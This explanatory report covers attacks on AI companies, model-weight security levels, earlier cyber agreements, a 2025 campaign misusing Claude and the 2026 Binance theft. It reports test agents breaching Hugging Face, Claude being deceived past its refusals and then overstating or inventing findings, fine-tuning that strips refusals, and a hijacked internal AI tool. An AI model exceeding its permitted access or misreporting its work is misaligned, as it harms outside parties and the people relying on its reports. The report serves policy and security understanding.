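# Cyberattacks on AI and technology companies and the calls for international cooperation on AI security

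## What attackers want from AI companies and how states can cooperate

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold software, research and customer data that criminals, competitors and foreign governments want. In 2025 and 2026, state-linked hackers attacked AI and technology companies or used the companies' tools to attack others, and US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American AI models. Models that the American company OpenAI was testing also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers download models. Governments and companies cited such attacks when they asked countries to cooperate on securing advanced AI, but they asked for quite different things, partly because the attacks threatened different things.

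A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Larger models have billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Most of their developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access over the internet, but some publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In security and law, attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and whether a state is responsible for it.

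### What there is to steal

An attacker who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only the much smaller cost of running it. The American research organisation RAND compared the two costs in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

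A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Paying customers use the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer cannot do this with a stolen copy. The stolen model may still refuse harmful requests, because developers train it to, but this protection is weak. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a fairly small number of additional training examples removed the refusals and left the model's abilities intact.

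Stolen model weights keep working on any suitable computer, and the company cannot disable them the way it can change a stolen password. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a developer publishes weights and later regrets it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person finds another copy or has already saved one. The developer also cannot make people who hold copies install corrections. A developer whose weights are stolen is in a worse position, since it may not know who has them.

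A stolen model loses value as AI progresses. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, someone who steals a model already on sale gains a lead of less than a year over what anyone can download for free. That may be enough for someone planning an attack, and a model the developer has not yet released would be worth more.

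A country with good engineers and plenty of computing power might well prefer research secrets to finished weights, because it can use them in its own next model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these secrets, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, are harder to contain than weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, which gives a company some chance of noticing or slowing a transfer, but an insight can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The main remedy is to let fewer colleagues know the whole insight, which at the higher levels of protection means restricting remote work, travel and ordinary discussion among researchers.

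Some threats come from people a company has hired. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including designs for custom hardware and software for training large models. Gekker and colleagues cite this conviction and also describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs at American companies.

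A rival may be able to copy a model without an insider or a break-in. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires only the kind of access the developer sells to everyone. The copy is usually imperfect, but the rival saves part of the cost of research.

Customer data and credentials (passwords and digital keys) are more familiar targets. Government agencies and firms in regulated industries put sensitive material into AI systems, and Gekker and colleagues report that these customers increasingly want proof that even the provider's own staff cannot read it. Spies may break in solely to get this material, and criminals can sell it or demand a ransom. Attackers want credentials mostly for the access they provide. RAND lists compromised credentials as one of nine categories of attack that can give access to a model's weights, alongside bribery, tampering with suppliers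 and physical break-ins.

### The record of thefts and the state of defences

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to Bengio and colleagues, whose report involved more than 100 experts and had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. News coverage up to early December 2026 also appears to contain no confirmed case. Leading companies have had other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

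RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, and neither leak seems to have involved hacking, so they do not contradict the finding of Bengio and colleagues.

The lack of publicly known thefts of model weights may offer little reassurance. National security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and that most intrusions by such actors last for years before anyone discovers them. Public evidence does not support a list of stolen models, so the case for protecting weights rests on their value and on what state hackers have done to other well-defended targets.

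RAND's study also introduced the scale that the field commonly uses, which has five security levels (SL1 to SL5). It defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, records of who had access |
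| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

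In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top level, "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Gekker and colleagues now estimate that a company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and government support. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

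These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the security levels relevant to state attackers. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable attackers.

Companies rarely disclose where they stand on the scale. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protecting model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, an expert guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate. If it is roughly right, most of these companies could not reliably stop even an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service.

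Gekker and colleagues published their agenda in July 2026, and much of it lists measures that do not yet exist. They interviewed senior specialists, then asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score the proposals at a workshop. The participants rated a national deterrence strategy as the most important. The United States has never said what it would do to a state that stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure, and no office in its government is responsible for deciding this. A public declaration also has a drawback, because naming AI systems as strategic assets shows adversaries what to target.

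The agenda's other gaps are more practical. Companies have no dedicated channel for telling one another about attacks, so the rest often don't learn of one company's failure until it recurs. Security standards exist, but auditors lack agreed procedures for checking whether a company follows them. Engineers have proposed a tamper-proof hardware module that would store a model's weights and allow only use of the model, but a finished version is probably several years away.

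Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that the recommendations could enlarge its market. That is a reason to read the sections on testing and auditing with some care, but it matters much less for deterrence, which would bring Irregular little obvious business.

### Protecting models and protecting everyone else

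Calls for "AI security" often treat two aims as one: protecting models from attackers, and protecting everyone else from attacks carried out with models or by them. Gekker and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition of the field. Theft connects the two aims, because a stolen model without safeguards can be used in further attacks, but a measure that achieves one aim may do nothing for the other.

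Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value. A hacker can still use the model to attack a hospital. Even perfect protection of a closed model does not prevent harm, since a customer with a valid account may misuse it. State-linked groups have done so, according to the AI companies' own analyses.

Agents that OpenAI was testing breached another company, Hugging Face, in an incident that was neither theft nor misuse by a customer. An expert in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* concluded that "what happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them". Defenses against intruders would not have addressed that problem, although some of the same measures, such as cutting a system off from the internet, can also contain agents.

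The two aims also attract different partners. Only a few companies build frontier models, so protecting weights directly concerns them and their home governments. A country without such a company gains little from helping to guard American weights, but it has hospitals, banks and power grids to defend. A proposal for "cooperation on AI security" may therefore win wide agreement as long as it doesn't specify which aim it covers.

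### Forms that cooperation can take

Shared warnings are probably the easiest form of cooperation to arrange. A government or company that detects an attack tells others how it worked so that they can look for the same signs. Governments can draw on classified intelligence about the hackers who target AI developers, which the developers do not see. But intelligence agencies worry about exposing their sources, and companies worry about liability, trade secrets and competition law. Gekker and colleagues suggest a dedicated body modelled on those in finance and energy, with rules on who may see a report and legal protection for those who file one in good faith.

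Common security standards would reduce the differences in security among developers. They could also help commercially, since a company that pays for costly protection alone may fall behind competitors that do not. But a standard achieves little by itself. In a separate study of how regulators in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get security rules followed, RAND identified four necessary elements: capable institutions with leadership support, requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. Compliance checks and enforcement are the hardest to arrange between countries, because a government would have to let outsiders examine its companies' defences.

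After an attack, several governments can jointly name the culprit and impose sanctions, such as asset freezes. They may also appeal to cyber norms, the non-binding standards that states have accepted for their conduct in cyberspace. Gekker and colleagues observe that the US government can generally trace major operations to their source, but finds it harder to produce proof that convinces the public. A joint statement adds weight to an accusation, but other governments will want to see evidence before they sign, which again raises the problem of protecting sources.

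Sharing access to defensive models is meant to protect everyone else. AI agents can find previously unknown flaws in software, which lets the owners repair them before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues mention that governments could encourage frontier companies to give defenders early and discounted access. But attackers could use the same agents to find flaws, so someone has to decide which countries and companies to trust. Each additional user with special access also adds an account that must be secured.

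The most ambitious form of cooperation is a binding limit on AI development, with verification so that each side can check that the other complies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the United States and China as example parties. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting AI chips in data centres and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but they need better protection against tampering. In 2024, the great majority of the methods the paper reviewed still needed years of research.

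They list protecting model weights among the work that has to begin early. An agreement on how a model may be used is hard to enforce if a stolen copy can run somewhere inspectors never visit. But they allow that very strong security, together with export controls on chips, might for a time let the United States control frontier development through its own laws, without a treaty. Better protection of weights can therefore help make an agreement with a rival possible or make one seem unnecessary, depending on who is protecting them and why.

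Warnings, standards and sanctions can work among allies, and sanctions usually target outsiders. Binding limits are of little use unless the main rivals join.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2023

In November 2023, before the attacks of 2025 and 2026, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Bengio and colleagues, the declaration placed particular safety risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The summit led to a lasting exchange of evidence through the *International AI Safety Report*, but it set no security requirements for companies.

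Later that month, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published voluntary guidelines for secure AI system development, backed by agencies from 18 countries, including their own. The guidelines give developers practical advice on security, from a system's design through to its daily operation. China was not among the 18, and the document it had signed earlier dealt with risk in general terms. Neither document set out what governments should do when one state steals from an AI company in another.

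## Earlier attacks that led to agreements: the 2015 US–China deal and the 2018 Paris Call

In September 2015 the US and Chinese presidents, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own firms. The deal was not made with AI companies in mind, but it is the closest precedent for an agreement against stealing AI technology. A security company counted Chinese intrusions both before and after the deal. In 2018, after two cyberattacks had spread around the world, more than 50 states backed a much broader text, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace.

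### The thefts and the threat of sanctions

In May 2014 an American grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army for cyber espionage against American companies. The United States had never before charged agents of a foreign state with this type of hacking. In *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014), the U.S. Department of Justice named the victims as five companies and a steelworkers' union in the nuclear, metals and solar industries.

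The alleged thefts tended to follow the victims' dealings with China. While Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants there and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, one officer took its pipe designs for the plants. The solar-panel maker SolarWorld lost thousands of files on its costs, production lines and legal advice at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese competitors were selling below fair value. The union lost e-mails about its strategy in trade disputes. Prosecutors also alleged that the unit had assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned company, including a "secret" database on the iron and steel industries, which was unusually direct evidence of who profited.

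China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014). Indicted hackers rarely face trial unless they travel to a country that extradites to the United States, according to Segal and Laskai in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. They also cite a commission's estimate that the theft of intellectual property by all methods cost the American economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent, but they concede that the effect of hacking on competitiveness is hard to measure.

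American pressure had grown in February 2013, when the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of theft to the same PLA unit. But it weakened that spring, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about American spying just as Obama was preparing to confront Xi. After indicting five officers, the government looked for broader penalties. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed asset freezes and other sanctions against people involved in serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. In late August, *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015) described a debate inside the government over "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals.

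Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit, and he sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party security official, ahead of him for several days of talks. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Weighing Sanctions Against China for Hacking* (2015), Obama then told business leaders that the United States was preparing measures to show that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". On the same day, Hackett (2015) relayed reports that the sanctions would wait until after the visit. Segal and Laskai believe that China negotiated because sanctions would have overshadowed the summit.

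### What Obama and Xi agreed

The presidents announced the deal on 25 September. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking. The ban covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the theft was committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

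That last phrase separates the forbidden theft from ordinary spying. Obama had made the same distinction in his talk to business leaders, between governments hacking one another for intelligence and industrial espionage. China had called the distinction hypocritical after Snowden's leaks but now accepted it, so both sides could go on stealing state secrets. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people, and officials traced the breach to China. As Bing notes in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*, the deal included no promise to refrain from that kind of spying.

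A stolen design for navigation equipment might help an army, a company or both, and the victim cannot tell from the traces in its network whether the theft was military or commercial espionage. The security company FireEye, which owned Mandiant, wrote in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that investigators often can't tell either without knowing how the thief finally uses the data. Defence contractors, and any firm whose products have military uses, arguably had no protection. The theft of a frontier AI model would be especially hard to classify, since the same weights can serve paying customers and an intelligence service.

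The deal also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue, to meet twice a year, to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The published terms included no inspections, no procedure for deciding whether either country had broken the promise about trade secrets, and no penalty for breaking it, but Obama kept the threat of sanctions as a way to enforce it.

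Less than two months later the G20, the group of large economies that includes both countries, adopted the idea at its summit in Turkey. The G20 (2015) leaders affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft and copied the phrase about competitive advantages word for word. They dropped "knowingly", which makes their version a little stricter, but replaced Obama and Xi's "will" with the weaker "should". In the same paragraph they endorsed the wider norms for states that a UN expert group had proposed that year. China made similar promises separately to Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany, which secured them through ordinary diplomacy rather than by threatening sanctions as the United States had.

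### Fewer intrusions, for disputed reasons

FireEye published its count in June 2016, nine months after the deal. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in the interests of the Chinese state. Its data came from investigating hacked organisations and monitoring its customers' networks, and it counted a compromise only where hackers had entered a network remotely. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 of them in American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere.

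The monthly figure collapsed. FireEye recorded more than 60 active compromises in February 2013, according to the press reports that China Digital Times (2016) collected. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. (A long intrusion apparently counts in every month it lasted, since months with 60 or 70 new ones would soon have exceeded the total of 262.)

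But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. A further drop came in the months before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The pressure that led to the agreement might have started the decline, and Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought it had helped. In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), he credited the threat of sanctions, the indictment, and the embarrassment caused by a report from Mandiant. He had founded Mandiant, so his judgement about the report deserves some caution. But FireEye sold protection against Chinese hackers and had little commercial reason to announce that their attacks had become rarer.

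Other explanations lie inside China. Xi was reorganising the military and bringing its scattered hacking units under central control, which ended with the creation of the Strategic Support Force in December 2015. A FireEye manager suggested that the reorganisation had caused an "administrative lull in operations". Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign, and officers who had used the army's hackers for private gain would have had good reason to stop. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith gave most of the credit to the campaign and the reorganisation, and some to American exposure of the hacking. These explanations are compatible, and FireEye combined several of them. The indictment, the reorganisation and the campaign overlapped, so their timing does little to show how much each contributed.

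The hackers may also have become harder to detect. American intelligence officials told The New York Times in 2016 that much of the work had moved from the PLA to China's intelligence agencies, which were more careful. That would have lowered FireEye's count even if the thefts had continued. In the intrusions FireEye listed at companies between late 2015 and mid-2016, hackers installed back doors, collected passwords and sometimes packed up files, but FireEye did not report seeing them take the files out. The hackers may have held back, or FireEye may have missed the last step. Meanwhile, the security firms saw more Chinese spying on Russia, Japan and South Korea. FireEye's monthly series combines American and foreign victims, so it can't show whether hackers spared American companies in particular.

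Later official statements suggest that at least part of the decline was real. In its 2018 report *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace*, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center still found Chinese activity at lower volumes than before the deal. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency also said attacks had dropped "dramatically", though he accused China of breaking its word in the same interview. His agency can see far more than one company's customers, and he had no obvious reason to play down the attacks.

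Fewer attacks did not necessarily mean less harm. Segal argued in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that the correct measure was the effect on American economic interests. A single theft of a valuable design can do more harm than dozens of intrusions that yield nothing.

### The charge that China broke the deal

Segal was writing about a September 2018 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The study, based on public reports and interviews with officials and security companies, found China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany, the three countries it examined. Joyce made his accusation that November, telling Reuters that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 US–China agreement.

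In December, American prosecutors indicted two hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, as members of a group called APT10. The group had broken into companies that run computer systems for other companies, and through them had reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said this violated China's 2015 commitment. Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), speaking for the State Department and Homeland Security in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, said only that they were "concerned" that it did. They dated the campaign to at least 2014, so it may have continued through the signing of the deal.

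Rosenstein's evidence about purpose was weaker than the evidence in 2014. He pointed out that many of the targets worked in industries that a Chinese government plan, Made in China 2025, had chosen to develop. That suggests a motive, but it doesn't show that any Chinese company received the stolen files, and whether a theft violates the 2015 agreement depends on whom it was meant to benefit. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, denied the accusations, saying in China Daily that the government had "never in any way participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets, and accused the United States of large-scale spying.

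Britain joined the accusation, and Foreign Secretary Jeremy Hunt said the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and to the G20 (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). The spread of the norm had some practical value here, because Britain could complain that China had broken a promise to it rather than only support an ally.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the renewed hacking. China may never have meant to give up commercial espionage and may have used the deal to win credit for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have kept the promise while relations were good and dropped it when the Trump administration began restricting Chinese investment and imposing tariffs. The tariffs cannot fully explain the hacking, because security companies had already reported widespread APT10 operations in 2017. The administration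 announced the tariffs in March 2018, in a memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) that listed Chinese hacking among the reasons. Still, China had less to gain by holding back once the tariffs were in place.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and the 2018 Paris Call

Two attacks in 2017 prompted a different kind of diplomacy. WannaCry, in May, locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, in June, looked similar but mainly destroyed data. Both spread automatically between computers, and their victims ranged from British hospitals to the Danish shipping company Maersk. Many victims had no part in any dispute with the attackers.

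In April 2018, 34 technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive, and not to help any government carry out cyberattacks. BloombergQuint's *Tech Industry Signs Accord to Protect People From Cyberattacks* (2018) noted that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple and Amazon had not signed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said WannaCry and NotPetya made the pact necessary. Microsoft's *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord* (2018) recounts that the company had already called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a set of international rules to protect civilians online, a few months before WannaCry. The attacks won support for part of that plan, but the rules that would have bound governments did not follow.

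French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call in November 2018. The Government of Canada's *Paris Call* (2020) describes its nine principles as a non-binding declaration. Supporters commit, among other things, to prevent interference in elections, protect the internet's basic infrastructure and stop private companies from hacking back at their attackers. One principle repeats the 2015 ban on stealing intellectual property for commercial advantage. The text also condemns malicious cyber activity in peacetime, without naming anyone responsible.

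The first supporters of the 2018 Paris Call included Japan, South Korea, Mexico and all members of the European Union, along with well over a hundred companies. The United States, China and Russia did not join. Russia's absence was the most revealing, because seven governments, including the American and the British, had jointly blamed it for NotPetya in February 2018, nine months before the Call. That joint accusation was probably the more demanding form of cooperation, since each government had to publicly accuse a specific state of a specific attack.

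By February 2021, the Paris Call's signatories had grown to include 79 states and 688 companies, according to the German Marshall Fund (2021), an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations. The United States joined that November, after a change of president. But the U.S. State Department (2021) stressed the text's "broadly framed language" and read it as consistent with the country's existing obligations, so on that reading joining required no change in American conduct.

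There is little evidence that the 2018 Paris Call changed anyone's conduct. Nobody seems to have compared attacks before and after it, as FireEye did for the 2015 deal. The German Marshall Fund studied how the initiative could work better and recommended concrete goals for the working groups, platforms for sharing information, a permanent liaison office and more effort to reach Africa and Asia. These are fairly basic things to be missing more than two years after the launch. The Call did bring companies and governments together around common principles, and France used nearly the same name for the 2026 Paris Call on AI.

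### Conditions for an agreement that holds

It took more than attacks to produce the 2015 deal, since American companies had been losing secrets for years before China promised anything. By September 2015 the United States had publicly identified the attackers, was legally prepared to punish the companies that benefited, and was about to host a summit that Xi wanted to go well. It also asked China to give up only commercial theft, which China could do, or at least promise to do, while continuing the rest of its espionage. The 2018 Paris Call followed WannaCry and NotPetya, but its supporters were mostly the attacks' victims and their allies, who gave up little by signing.

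The 2015 deal seems to have held, as far as it did, for reasons outside its text. If American pressure explains the decline in hacking, the promise could last only as long as that pressure and the good relations that made restraint worthwhile. The deal may instead have mostly recorded a decision China had already made, if Xi's reforms explain the decline. The wording also made a breach hard to prove, because it banned theft only for certain purposes. A ban on taking certain things for any purpose would be easier to check, but it would also restrict the spying that both governments wanted to keep, which is probably why they didn't agree on one.

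Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the decline in intrusions in the better documented one, the US–China deal, has at least four competing explanations. Still, they suggest that the first things to check about an agreement are whether the suspected attacker has signed it, what it would lose by cheating, and who would notice. Cheating would be especially hard to notice if it involved stealing model weights. FireEye could report a decline because it had already been detecting dozens of intrusions a month. No theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, so outsiders would have no comparable figure to track after an agreement.

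## State-linked hackers and AI tools: the 2025 Claude campaign and the 2026 Binance theft

A hostile government can usually buy access to an AI model from its developer instead of stealing it. In September 2025, hackers with accounts at the American AI company Anthropic used its model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and hijacked one of the company's own AI tools during the attack. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

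### What Anthropic found

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent and closing the hackers' accounts. It disclosed the campaign publicly in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The hackers attacked many of them at once through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

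The hackers chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. Claude then explored the targets' networks, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers lied to it about who they were and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In a shorter web version of the report, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, including whether to go from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the results and approving what to keep.

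Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. Claude searched one technology company's databases for confidential business information. Whether that broke the 2015 US–China deal depends on whether the hackers meant to help Chinese companies, which Anthropic did not discuss.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was describing a model from 2025, and newer models are considerably better at long tasks.

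### The dispute over the evidence

China denied involvement, and security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its claims. The complaint is largely fair. The report names no victims and lacks technical indicators, which are traces such as network addresses that other companies could use to search their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group but did not explain why.

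MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and techniques, wrote more cautiously of a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details. Victims often want confidentiality, and publishing detailed indicators shows hackers how they were detected. The company shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. But it said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences, and the public report alone gives defenders little to search for.

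Anthropic's claims about what Claude did deserve more trust than its claims about who the hackers were, because it could see the hackers' requests and Claude's answers. It had to infer who was behind the accounts, and outsiders cannot check that inference without the evidence.

The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Anthropic derived it from the number, speed and pattern of the requests, but a single human decision about which company to attack may matter more than a thousand requests. Hacking software also automated much of the routine work long before Claude existed, and this group relied mostly on freely available security tools. Claude seems to have replaced the skilled person who reads one tool's output and decides which to use next, which is an important change because such people are scarce. But Anthropic did not estimate what the same group could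 have done without Claude.

Anthropic first wrote in the web version that the attack made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large, but the corrected figure still supports Anthropic's point that no human team could have kept up.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It argued that the abilities the hackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence, and it sells Claude to defenders. But the report was also embarrassing, because Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed for a while and that its model had made things up. Anthropic was a little franker about the errors in the full report, where it wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings", than in the web version, where it described them as occasional.

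### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic improved its systems for detecting misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It advised security teams to try AI for defence and urged other developers to keep investing in safeguards. It also wanted companies to share more information about threats. It did not ask governments for an international agreement or for any measure against China.

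Sharing information about hackers would help AI developers block them. If Anthropic closes an account, the same people can go to another developer, which won't recognise them without a warning. Anthropic thought that hackers were probably using other frontier models in similar ways, though it could observe only its own. Warnings wouldn't stop hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers, because they don't need an account.

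Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse, including one in September 2026. Such reports spread knowledge of attackers' habits, but the one on GTG-1002 gave governments little to act on publicly. It identified the group only by that label, which is Anthropic's own, and named no person, company or agency that a government could charge or sanction. In 2014, by contrast, American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers by name, which added to the pressure that preceded the 2015 deal. Anthropic may have told the authorities more in private.

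### The theft from Binance

Binance published its first detailed account of the 29 October theft on 3 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises it and gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The operation began in June. The hackers got into engineers' computers through a fake job interview and through software hidden in an advertisement, then used another engineer's computer to take the money. Binance noticed the theft the day it happened, but the hackers were still removing funds nearly four hours after they had started.

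On 20 October, nine days before the theft, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach the computers of two more engineers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) also describes the tool as part of Binance's explanation.

This account comes from Binance, the victim, and may still change. The company at first blamed a single engineer's laptop, then found further points of entry. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

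The FBI took two days to attribute the Binance theft to North Korea, declaring on 31 October that the country "was responsible", according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. It blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group that it had also held responsible for the $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The analysis company Chainalysis attributes losses of more than $13 billion since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, Greig notes.

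Outsiders could check more of this case than of Anthropic's. The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money, and most transactions between such addresses are public. Independent companies could therefore trace the funds. The transactions do not show who controls an address, so attributing the theft to North Korea required other evidence.

### How much AI contributed to the theft

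Some people blamed AI before Binance had explained how the hackers got in. On 30 October, the day after the theft, Eric Schiffer predicted a "bloodbath of AI hacking", as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected AI to make such thefts much worse soon, but that forecast is not evidence that the Binance hackers used AI.

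Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He was speaking of hacking in general, and he had a reason to stress the attackers' advantages rather than his company's mistakes.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed. He told The Jerusalem Post that "the new thing here is not that the attacker had AI", but that the victim did. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of stolen passwords, were familiar, and he said "none of it required a model". He considered this the first large public case to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

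Ori Segal might gain from a story about fake interviews, since Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but his advice did little to promote it. He told companies not to rely on spotting a fake recruiter and to run unfamiliar code only on disposable virtual machines. He also wanted them to promise not to punish employees who reported falling for a fake interview, because reporting it would mean admitting they were looking for another job.

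His argument shows that the hackers could have managed most of the theft without AI of their own, but not that they did. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, cites security experts who believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. A well-written message from a recruiter looks the same to the victim whether a person or a model wrote it. The hackers also erased many of their traces, so Binance may never learn how they prepared.

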